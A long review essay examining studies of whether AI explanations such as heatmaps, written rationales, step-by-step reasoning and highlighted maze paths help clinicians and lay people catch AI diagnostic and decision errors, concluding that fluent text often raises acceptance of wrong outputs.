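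In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), the same group asked 12 experienced radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports to read 18 examinations each, then showed them Grad-CAM heatmaps and the AI's diagnosis. The radiographers agreed with the AI's diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations but disagreed with its heatmaps 45.8% of the time on abnormal examinations. Their trust was lower when they disagreed with the heatmap, but they almost never said they would change their own decision in response to the AI.

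This study cannot measure error-catching, because it used the radiographers' own majority view as the correct answer. If the AI was right and most of the radiographers were wrong, the case would count as an AI error. Given the mismatch between the two kinds of agreement, the radiographers probably accepted many of the diagnoses whose maps they disagreed with. This fits the finding in Saporta and colleagues' chest X-ray study that heatmaps often miss the disease even when the model reports it correctly.

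### More confidence in skin diagnoses

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, agree with Ghassemi and her colleagues that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not why. A dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in the highlighted area may assume the model used that sign, even if it responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same place. Chanda's team call this the interpretability gap and warn that it encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

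One research team built an AI system that diagnoses melanoma or an ordinary mole and gives explanations specific to dermatology, then tested it with dermatologists in three phases. The system's explanations agreed closely with the dermatologists' own. The dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with a conventional AI that gave no explanations, and they trusted it more.

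The comparison with unexplained AI strengthens the design, but higher confidence is useful only if it rises more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy did not improve over conventional AI. Errors can also go unnoticed when the system's explanations match the dermatologists' reasons. If the system wrongly calls a mole a melanoma and names a feature that dermatologists also associate with melanoma, the explanation will look familiar, and a dermatologist may become more certain of a wrong answer. Closing the interpretability gap would show her which feature to check, which a heatmap cannot do, but she would still have to check it.

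### What the reviews count

Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and found 51. Of these, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. In 37 studies, the explanation was a heatmap or something similar that scored parts of the image or other inputs. Of the 33 studies that directly measured understanding, 25 reported a benefit, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust.

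Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, both with formats designed for that purpose. One had mixed results because explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in both right and wrong predictions. A study of 16 orthopaedists found no effect from coloured maps. The other two found harm. In one, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the researchers added tumour maps and other detail to a simple AI output. Each study is too small to be strong evidence alone, but they don't support the idea that an ordinary heatmap acts as a safeguard.

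The review reports that 23 of 34 studies found a positive effect on clinical decisions, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the review accepts comparisons with no AI at all as well as with unexplained AI. It counts the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction and not the heatmap. Some of the other positive results may have the same problem. The study it rates as most rigorous had 118 participants who were not medical experts, although the review is about clinicians.

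Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer still. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. That result is reassuring about overreliance, but physicians who ignore an accurate model will not benefit from its heatmaps either. In another, a system that explained its grading of narrowed neck arteries improved diagnosis at three centres. A separate eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which limits how well explanations can warn them of errors.

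The second review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), set a higher minimum study size of 30 health professionals and covered tasks beyond imaging. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found that it improved, six found no effect and two found that it got worse.

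A count like this is hard to interpret because the same explanation can improve performance where the AI is usually right and reduce it where the AI is often wrong. Jackson and colleagues also note that 12 of their 45 studies used simulated AI systems and only two took place in real clinics.

Three of the studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. One of these appears to be the comparison of boxes and typical cases, which is weaker evidence than the other two because it had no group without explanations. By contrast, two studies found that clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. Developers hope for this reaction, but the radiographers who lost trust in the AI's heatmaps hardly ever changed a decision.

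## Are written explanations safer than heatmaps?

Heatmaps changed few of the clinicians' decisions in the experiments on marked images. A written explanation could do more, because it can name a feature to check. If the explanation is "visible lung edge with no vessels beyond it", the radiologist can look beyond the line and reject the diagnosis of pneumothorax if she finds vessels there. But Khanna and colleagues' medical students chose the wrong drug after following fluent explanations, and that study did not test heatmaps. Two research teams have compared text with heatmaps on the same cases, and a third has compared several kinds of text.

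### Moles and melanomas

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). Nature Medicine published a later version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the department where Xu works.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier advised them, and the researchers picked the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. One showed only the classifier's prediction and confidence. The other three added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.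 GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever label the classifier had given.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose or fell once they saw the advice.

| | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Average | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade-press report on the Nature Medicine article, gives the same gain and loss for written explanations and the same loss for predictions shown without explanations.

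The written explanations did best on average because the AI was right five times in six. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other AI accuracies, which they might not, written explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57.5% of the time, since 6.5 / (6.5 + 4.8) = 0.575. With either format, these people would have done better alone if the AI had been right less than about 60% of the time. So for nearly any AI accurate enough to be worth using, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than a bare prediction.

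Written explanations were also the worst of the four formats at helping people catch the AI's errors. Over 1,000 photographs, with an AI that is right five times in six, replacing the bare prediction with a written explanation would add 40 right answers where the AI was right and remove 11 where it was wrong. The change would do net harm if the extra mistakes were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as the mistakes it prevented. Most of the improvement from AI help came on harmless moles, which people had been mistaking for melanomas. Such a false alarm usually just leads to a doctor's visit, so the change could easily do net harm if many of the extra mistakes were missed melanomas.

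None of the formats seems to have made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People's unaided accuracy was 69.7% overall. If it was the same on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, then their d′ after the advice, a measure of how well they told right predictions from wrong ones, was between 0.91 and 0.93 with all four formats. Assuming 60% or 80% unaided accuracy on the AI's errors changes d′, but bare predictions and written explanations stay within about 0.02 of each other. The formats differed in how much they led people to agree with the AI.

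The gaps between formats are also uncertain. The heatmap's extra loss of 0.7 points is too small to be meaningful. In the researchers' statistical model, the extra loss from written explanations was 4.8 points compared with the bare prediction, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, and only the people who answered alone first could show a change. The figure for each format on wrong advice is therefore probably based on about 160 decisions, and the 6.5-point gap on a difference of about ten decisions.

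### What made the text convincing

Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it would support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an August 2026 MIT News article by Zewe, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A misplaced heatmap looks odd to some people, but a vague sentence about an irregular border is hard to recognize as wrong because it fits most moles.

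GPT-4V rarely invented signs. More often, it cited the standard warning signs of melanoma when the mole showed them only partly or unclearly. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation described the mole as asymmetrical, with a suspicious border and colour. Melanomas are often asymmetrical, so a lay reader who looked back at the mole would see the asymmetry and take it as confirmation. The reader would need to have seen many moles to know that the asymmetry was too slight to matter.

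When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so people had less reason to seek a second opinion when they most needed one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and that newer models might have different effects.

### Physicians with little to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, without the patient's history. They entered up to three ranked diagnoses instead of choosing between two answers. Most of the cases were eczema, Lyme disease and two other conditions that doctors find harder to recognise on darker skin. A different classifier gave the advice and was right about 79% of the time.

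The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check it against their own knowledge, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall.

The 11.5% starting accuracy makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, and a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss. Overreliance among physicians would therefore be mostly invisible in the accuracy figures. It was visible in the yes-or-no task because anyone who accepted a wrong prediction gave a wrong answer. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 19 physicians per format answered alone first, and each saw two or three wrong predictions.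 Wrong advice could then have overturned only five or six right answers per format.

The physicians' full lists suggest that they were quite open to the AI's suggestions. The share with the right diagnosis in the top three rose from 16.1% to about 60%, far more than the share with the right diagnosis first. Many physicians therefore seem to have added the AI's diagnosis below their own. If they also listed the AI's wrong diagnoses below their own, first-choice accuracy would not have shown it.

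To check whether the difference came from the task and not the people, the researchers gave the same cases to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Part of this evidence comes from counting "deferential" participants, meaning those who got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. This measure can't separate deference from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both photographs shown with wrong advice about three times in four, and would count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice, because less accurate people are more likely to miss both photographs with or without an AI.

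Written explanations helped the physicians least. Their first-choice accuracy rose 17.7 points with text and 25.8 points with the bare prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for text to a 4.4-point advantage. However, physicians who saw the text were better at judging when they were right. Their confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the better match held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know which of their answers are shaky can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

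### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice in both experiments. Half answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The other half answered with the advice and photograph shown together, then answered again with the advice hidden. This second answer kept the effort equal between the two orders.

The order made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The gaps, about half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, could easily be due to chance. The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points across the formats and was not statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written explanations. Xu takes this as a sign that even physicians can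 lose their resistance when an explanation comes before their own judgement.

Each of the eight combinations of format and order would have had about 19 physicians, so the 19-point rise amounts to about four people. The deferential label is unreliable for physicians too. The experiment gives only weak support for the claim in the preprint's abstract that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The claim is plausible, though, because a first impression can anchor later judgement.

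### Text, a heatmap or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Participants' accuracy when the AI's finding was wrong therefore measured how often they caught its errors.

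Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next, but the same classifier made all the predictions. The researchers chose cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they copied radiologists' ways of expressing certainty and doubt.

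Averaged over all cases, no condition was significantly better than another. On wrong findings, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Each condition had about 500 decisions about wrong findings, several times as many as Xu and colleagues probably had per format.

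On average, the clinicians ranked text first, even though it misled them, and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text. They spent 36 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation, about 40 with a heatmap and 43 with text, so the extra acceptance with text did not come from hurrying.

Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the finding is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a cloudy area at the base of the lung but calls it by the wrong name. The researchers then sorted the cases into four kinds.

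| | Explanation rated poorly | Explanation rated well |
|---|---|---|
| AI finding wrong | "Revealing" | "Misleading" |
| AI finding right | "Confusing" | "Convincing" |

In a "revealing" example, the AI wrongly reported a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped clinicians notice the error. In a "misleading" example, the AI wrongly reported bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but its explanations contained much that was true, and clinicians were more likely to agree with it. Across misleading cases, participants who saw only text explanations were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. So an AI that describes images more accurately does not necessarily help reviewers catch more of its errors, because an accurate description makes a wrong diagnosis harder to notice.

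Combining text with a heatmap worked best in "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the finding. In these cases, participants who saw the combination were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. Some of the paper's results lost significance when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but this benefit remained.

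The heatmap may help by letting the reader check the text against it. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, a clinician can notice the mismatch without knowing the diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians combined the visual and written cues, but they did not test this. However, people who solved Cabitza and colleagues' logic puzzles did not reliably notice when the explanation didn't match the advice.

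When a good explanation came with a wrong finding, or a poor explanation with a correct one, participants did worse with the combination than with no explanation, by an estimated 3.9 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Reviewers cannot choose their cases, so whether the combination helps overall depends on how often wrong findings come with visibly poor explanations. The researchers balanced their sample so that every level of explanation quality appeared about equally often. This was probably less favourable to the combination than ordinary use because, as they note, wrong findings generally come with much less correct explanations. However, Chapagai and colleagues' maps fell on the chest for nearly all of one network's false findings, so a reviewer may not see many heatmaps that reveal an error.

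These doctors and students accepted more wrong findings when they had text alone, whereas the primary care physicians appeared to resist its influence. The difference probably has more to do with measurement than with expertise, because accepting a wrong finding always counted as an error in the yes-or-no task but mostly did not in the skin task.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Specialists might use written explanations differently, since they know enough to check each claim. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, typing each answer as free text. The cases came from a series of image puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine, and each included a short history and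 at least one CT or MRI scan.

One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format. The first format was a short answer with a diagnosis and little or no explanation. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification. The third was a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of the reasoning ending in one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in place.

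Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw short answers, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, which the researchers take as acceptance of the advice. For ranked lists, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

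| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis accepted, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis accepted, explanation incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
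| Wrong diagnosis accepted, explanation incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when they came with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% when they came with short answers. This does not suggest that the reasoning helped them spot errors. In this task, radiologists could also reject a wrong diagnosis without giving the correct one.

Some of the gain came from more accurate advice. With GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step, these radiologists had correct advice on 16 of the 20 cases, against 15 for the group with short answers. If nine in ten radiologists accepted the better advice, the extra correct case could add up to about 4.5 percentage points to average accuracy. The prompt could change the answer as well as its presentation. In the paper's example, a 59-year-old woman had a mass behind one eye, which had been blind for years,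 and tumours in her liver and spine. GPT-4's step-by-step answer, melanoma that had spread from the eye, was correct. Its ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

The rest of the gain seems to have come from correct diagnoses. The clearest difference between step-by-step reasoning and short answers was on correct diagnoses with incorrect explanations, which radiologists accepted 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with short answers. Accepting them was correct, but radiologists who were checking each step critically would not be expected to agree most readily when some steps were wrong. It seems more likely that the longer text made the diagnoses more convincing. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the short ones 63.

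In one of two further analyses, Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the AI's accuracy, using a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times higher with step-by-step reasoning than with short answers (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). This is evidence that the format itself helped, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from catching errors.

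The other analysis kept only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% with no AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that the restriction also removes the cases where the format mattered most. Because accuracy was near or above 90% in every AI group, GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of the remaining cases, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone corrects its errors.

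The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect on error detection in either direction. About 25 radiologists saw each format, and the step-by-step version was wrong on four cases, so only roughly 100 decisions involved wrong step-by-step advice. The wrong advice on those four cases may also have been harder to reject than the wrong short answers on five cases. The short answers often contained some reasoning, so the experiment had no group that saw diagnoses without any explanation.

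#### Lists of possible diagnoses

The ranked lists had the worst result for error-catching. When GPT-4's first-listed diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it was not. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first diagnosis, the right one was lower on the list. One might expect a list from an AI to encourage doubt, because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses, called differential diagnoses, partly to avoid settling on one answer too early.

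Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. They cite research in which people tended to underestimate how much was missing from fault trees, which are diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure. This may explain some of the effect, but it does not explain why radiologists kept choosing the wrong first item when the right one was on the list. They may have treated the ranking as evidence. The cases also differed between formats, because the list prompt led GPT-4 to give seven wrong first answers, some of which may have been especially tempting.

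### Errors inside the reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning can protect a reviewer only if she notices when a step is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reasoning to find out which kinds people notice. In each case, an AI judged whether an everyday scene, presented with an image and a short text, was morally acceptable. Such judgements are very different from radiology. The researchers chose them as a worst case because readers have strong intuitions and no outside fact to check the verdict against.

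GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning for 400 scenes, and two people checked it. The researchers then left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that was not in the image or the text. They also varied the tone, using words such as "possibly" to hedge and "clearly" to sound confident. Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers read one example and reported whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

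| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported errors in 15.5% of sound reasoning, so some of their reports on flawed reasoning were probably luck. Their d′, which corrects for these false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. A contradiction or an invented detail is on the page, but a reader can find a missing step only by knowing that it should be there. For the skin fold on the chest X-ray, the text could correctly describe a thin line near the top of the lung but leave out that the line continues past the edge of the chest. The radiologist would then have to think of checking where the line ends herself.

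Missing steps also appear to be the most common error in practice. The researchers collected reasoning from six models on 200 scenes and used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors, with people checking a sample. They found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the model. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people also leave out steps they think are obvious. Readers may have accepted some gaps for that reason.

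A second AI could in principle check the reasoning before a reviewer sees it, but the models had the same weakness as the human readers. The six models detected 30% to 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. They detected 31% of missing steps when asked a generic question and 79% when given a description of the kinds of error to look for, while the false alarm rate on sound reasoning stayed at 20%. When asked specifically to look for missing steps, they detected 90% but also raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

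A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of confident versions, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include versions with sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm, so part of the difference may come from readers being less suspicious in general rather than worse at finding real errors.

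Readers who noticed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, nearly the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Agreement was also lower among those who noticed, at 3.30 compared with 4.08. Park and colleagues did not assign people to notice or miss errors, so they cannot tell how much noticing an error lowered trust and how much liking the verdict made people less inclined to look for one. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the reader missed the gap and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details.

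## Which explanation formats have improved error detection?

In Park and colleagues' study, readers noticed contradictions in an AI's reasoning far more often than missing steps, which are harder to check for. This fits what several researchers had already proposed, that an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if checking it is easier than doing the task and the check bears on whether the answer is right.

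Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's prediction. An explanation can be easy to follow, or spell out the AI's reasoning, without letting people do this. In their reading, the explanations in many earlier experiments gave people no way to check the answer. They doubt that new formats will help much, because in most tasks no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

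A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two and leaves no doubt. A diagnosis of pneumonia is harder to check. A heatmap may direct a radiologist to the right lower lung in a second, but she must still decide whether the shadow there is an infection, which is the task she started with.

An explanation can also be easy to check or relevant to whether the AI is right without being both. A heatmap is quick to look at but may have little bearing on whether the finding is real. A paragraph comparing a patient's cholesterol with the recommended targets is directly relevant to the choice of drug, but checking it takes about as much knowledge as choosing the drug.

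Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. Judged by outcome, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake, but it can be a sensible strategy if the AI is usually right and the reviewer cannot check the answer. The error detection rate measures only outcomes, so a low rate does not prove that reviewers were careless.

### Mazes with visible errors

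Vasconcelos and colleagues used a maze task in which they could control how hard the problem was and how hard the explanation was to check. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant accepted it or chose another. Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no task.

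In most of the experiments, the simulated AI suggested the right exit for exactly 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people in pilot studies got right. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Across five experiments, 731 online workers practised with feedback and then did the test mazes without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw one of four explanations:

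- a red line along the AI's path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong
- the same path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right")
- a red line that stopped at the wall it would have had to cross
- a red line that turned blue after crossing a wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues report most of the differences as estimates from a statistical model. These estimates make sense only as differences in log-odds, so the table converts them to odds ratios, where the odds are the number of wrong suggestions accepted for each one rejected. With an odds ratio of 5.7, for example, a group that accepted 50% of wrong suggestions without an explanation would accept about 15% with the red line.

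| Format | Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, relative to the red line (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Easy | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| No explanation | Medium | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| No explanation | Hard | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Written directions | Medium | 5.1 (1.7 to 16) |
| Written directions | Hard | 5.1 (2.0 to 13) |

The red line clearly helped on hard mazes. On easy mazes, the estimated effect is close to zero, though the interval is very wide. The line should save people almost no work there, because finding the route takes little more work than following the line. On medium mazes, the estimate is a reduction, as the team had predicted, but the interval includes no effect. Written directions were no better than a suggestion alone at any maze size.

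In an exploratory follow-up on hard mazes, 16 people saw the line that stopped at the wall, and 15 saw the line that turned blue. Compared with no explanation, the line that stopped reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 28, with an interval from about 4 to more than 200. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group judged only about 45 wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could be several per cent.

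Raising the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. In that experiment, the red line again did much better than the suggestion alone.

In the last experiment, participants chose between a suggestion without an explanation for full pay and one with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until participants had no preference. Out of 100 credits, participants gave up about 19 more for the red line than for the written directions, and about 17 more for the red line on medium mazes than on easy ones. The format they valued more was also the one that helped them catch errors, whereas Kayser and colleagues' clinicians ranked text first even though it misled them.

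### How far a maze is from an X-ray

In the mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an unbroken path from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, while a path through a wall shows that the AI's explanation doesn't support its suggestion. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't allow this kind of check. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights in image classification, unlike the paths in their mazes, give incomplete information about a model's behaviour.

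The researchers also wrote "perfect" explanations so that poor quality would not affect the results. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. Errors from real models are rarely this easy to spot, and in Chapagai and colleagues' study, many of the false findings had plausible heatmaps.

The formats that worked best depend on software that can already detect the error. To stop a line at a wall or turn it blue, the software has to detect the wall, so it could simply withdraw the wrong suggestion instead. The 0% result therefore shows that people reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong, but it is little help in showing people errors that the software cannot find.

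The paper does not report how people handled correct suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, overall accuracy on hard mazes was higher with the red line. Since four in five suggestions were correct, the red line can't have made people reject many of the correct ones.

Before the maze experiments, the same team had begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant answer highlighted. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both early, with far fewer participants than planned. They concluded that even the hard version was too easy, since people could skim five paragraphs for key words. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the hard version without explanations wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched. The team's account is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the result. Unless researchers measure the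 effort of checking in advance, they can use this account to explain any outcome.

### Hard to work out or hard to judge

The mazes took effort to solve, but anyone who kept going would find a single clear answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues wanted to test a different kind of difficulty that they think is closer to medicine, where one image is no more complex than another but the diagnosis is less clear. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple word-based model suggested an answer. About half of the participants also saw the words that, according to LIME, counted most for and against the suggestion.

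The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the share each of the five professions would get if everyone guessed at random. If 80% of people choose the same profession, difficulty is 0.25, and if 60% do, it is 0.5. The test used 14 biographies that the model got wrong, with difficulty scores from 0.1 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of these with the AI's advice, mixed with 14 that the model got right.

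On easy biographies, people shown highlighted words agreed with the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the people with highlights agreed more often. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, except that the two groups did about equally well on the hardest biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

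The evidence is not strong. The link between difficulty and the effect of the highlights was barely significant for agreement (p = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy. When the researchers compared each group with unaided answers, the two groups did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. Both groups chose the suggested wrong answers more often than unaided people did, even on the easiest biographies.

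The researchers started with 30 biographies that the model had got wrong and asked 12 volunteers to label them. They left out 11 because the volunteers' most common answer was the same wrong answer as the model's, so agreement on those biographies would not show that the AI had influenced anyone. That was sensible, but it meant the experiment did not test prior-driven errors, which are the hardest to catch.

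Highlights helped on hard mazes and on easy biographies, and the effort needed to check an answer can explain both results. The red line made a hard maze quick to check, but highlighted words left a hard biography as ambiguous as before. Zhang and colleagues recommend highlights for large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation (deciding which posts break a site's rules). For harder decisions, they suggest information that experts already use, such as references to the medical literature.

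In one of the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar, which most people can check at a glance once they see the suggested correction. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with no explanation, and fewer still with full explanations.

### Showing more than one answer

If the AI argues for more than one answer, the reader can't take the existence of an argument as a sign of correctness.

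In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowd workers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. Those who used explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance but did not significantly outperform the search engine. Showing explanations with search results was no better than showing search results alone.

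The search engine may have done well because it supplied text that the model did not write. When a model is wrong, its argument for the correct answer may also be weak, so a reader who compares its arguments for both answers could choose the wrong one. Bansal and colleagues found a similarly limited effect when they highlighted text for both labels in beer reviews.

Sun and colleagues have worked on a related format for fact-checking, using explanations that describe why the model is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes this work and a user study of how evidence and explanations each help people validate an AI's verdict. In principle, an explanation that names two conflicting sources gives readers more to check than a confidence score does, because they can read the sources.

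Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. They built a set of 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. They tested the format on 191 questions on which the model was least confident, because a person might help most with those.

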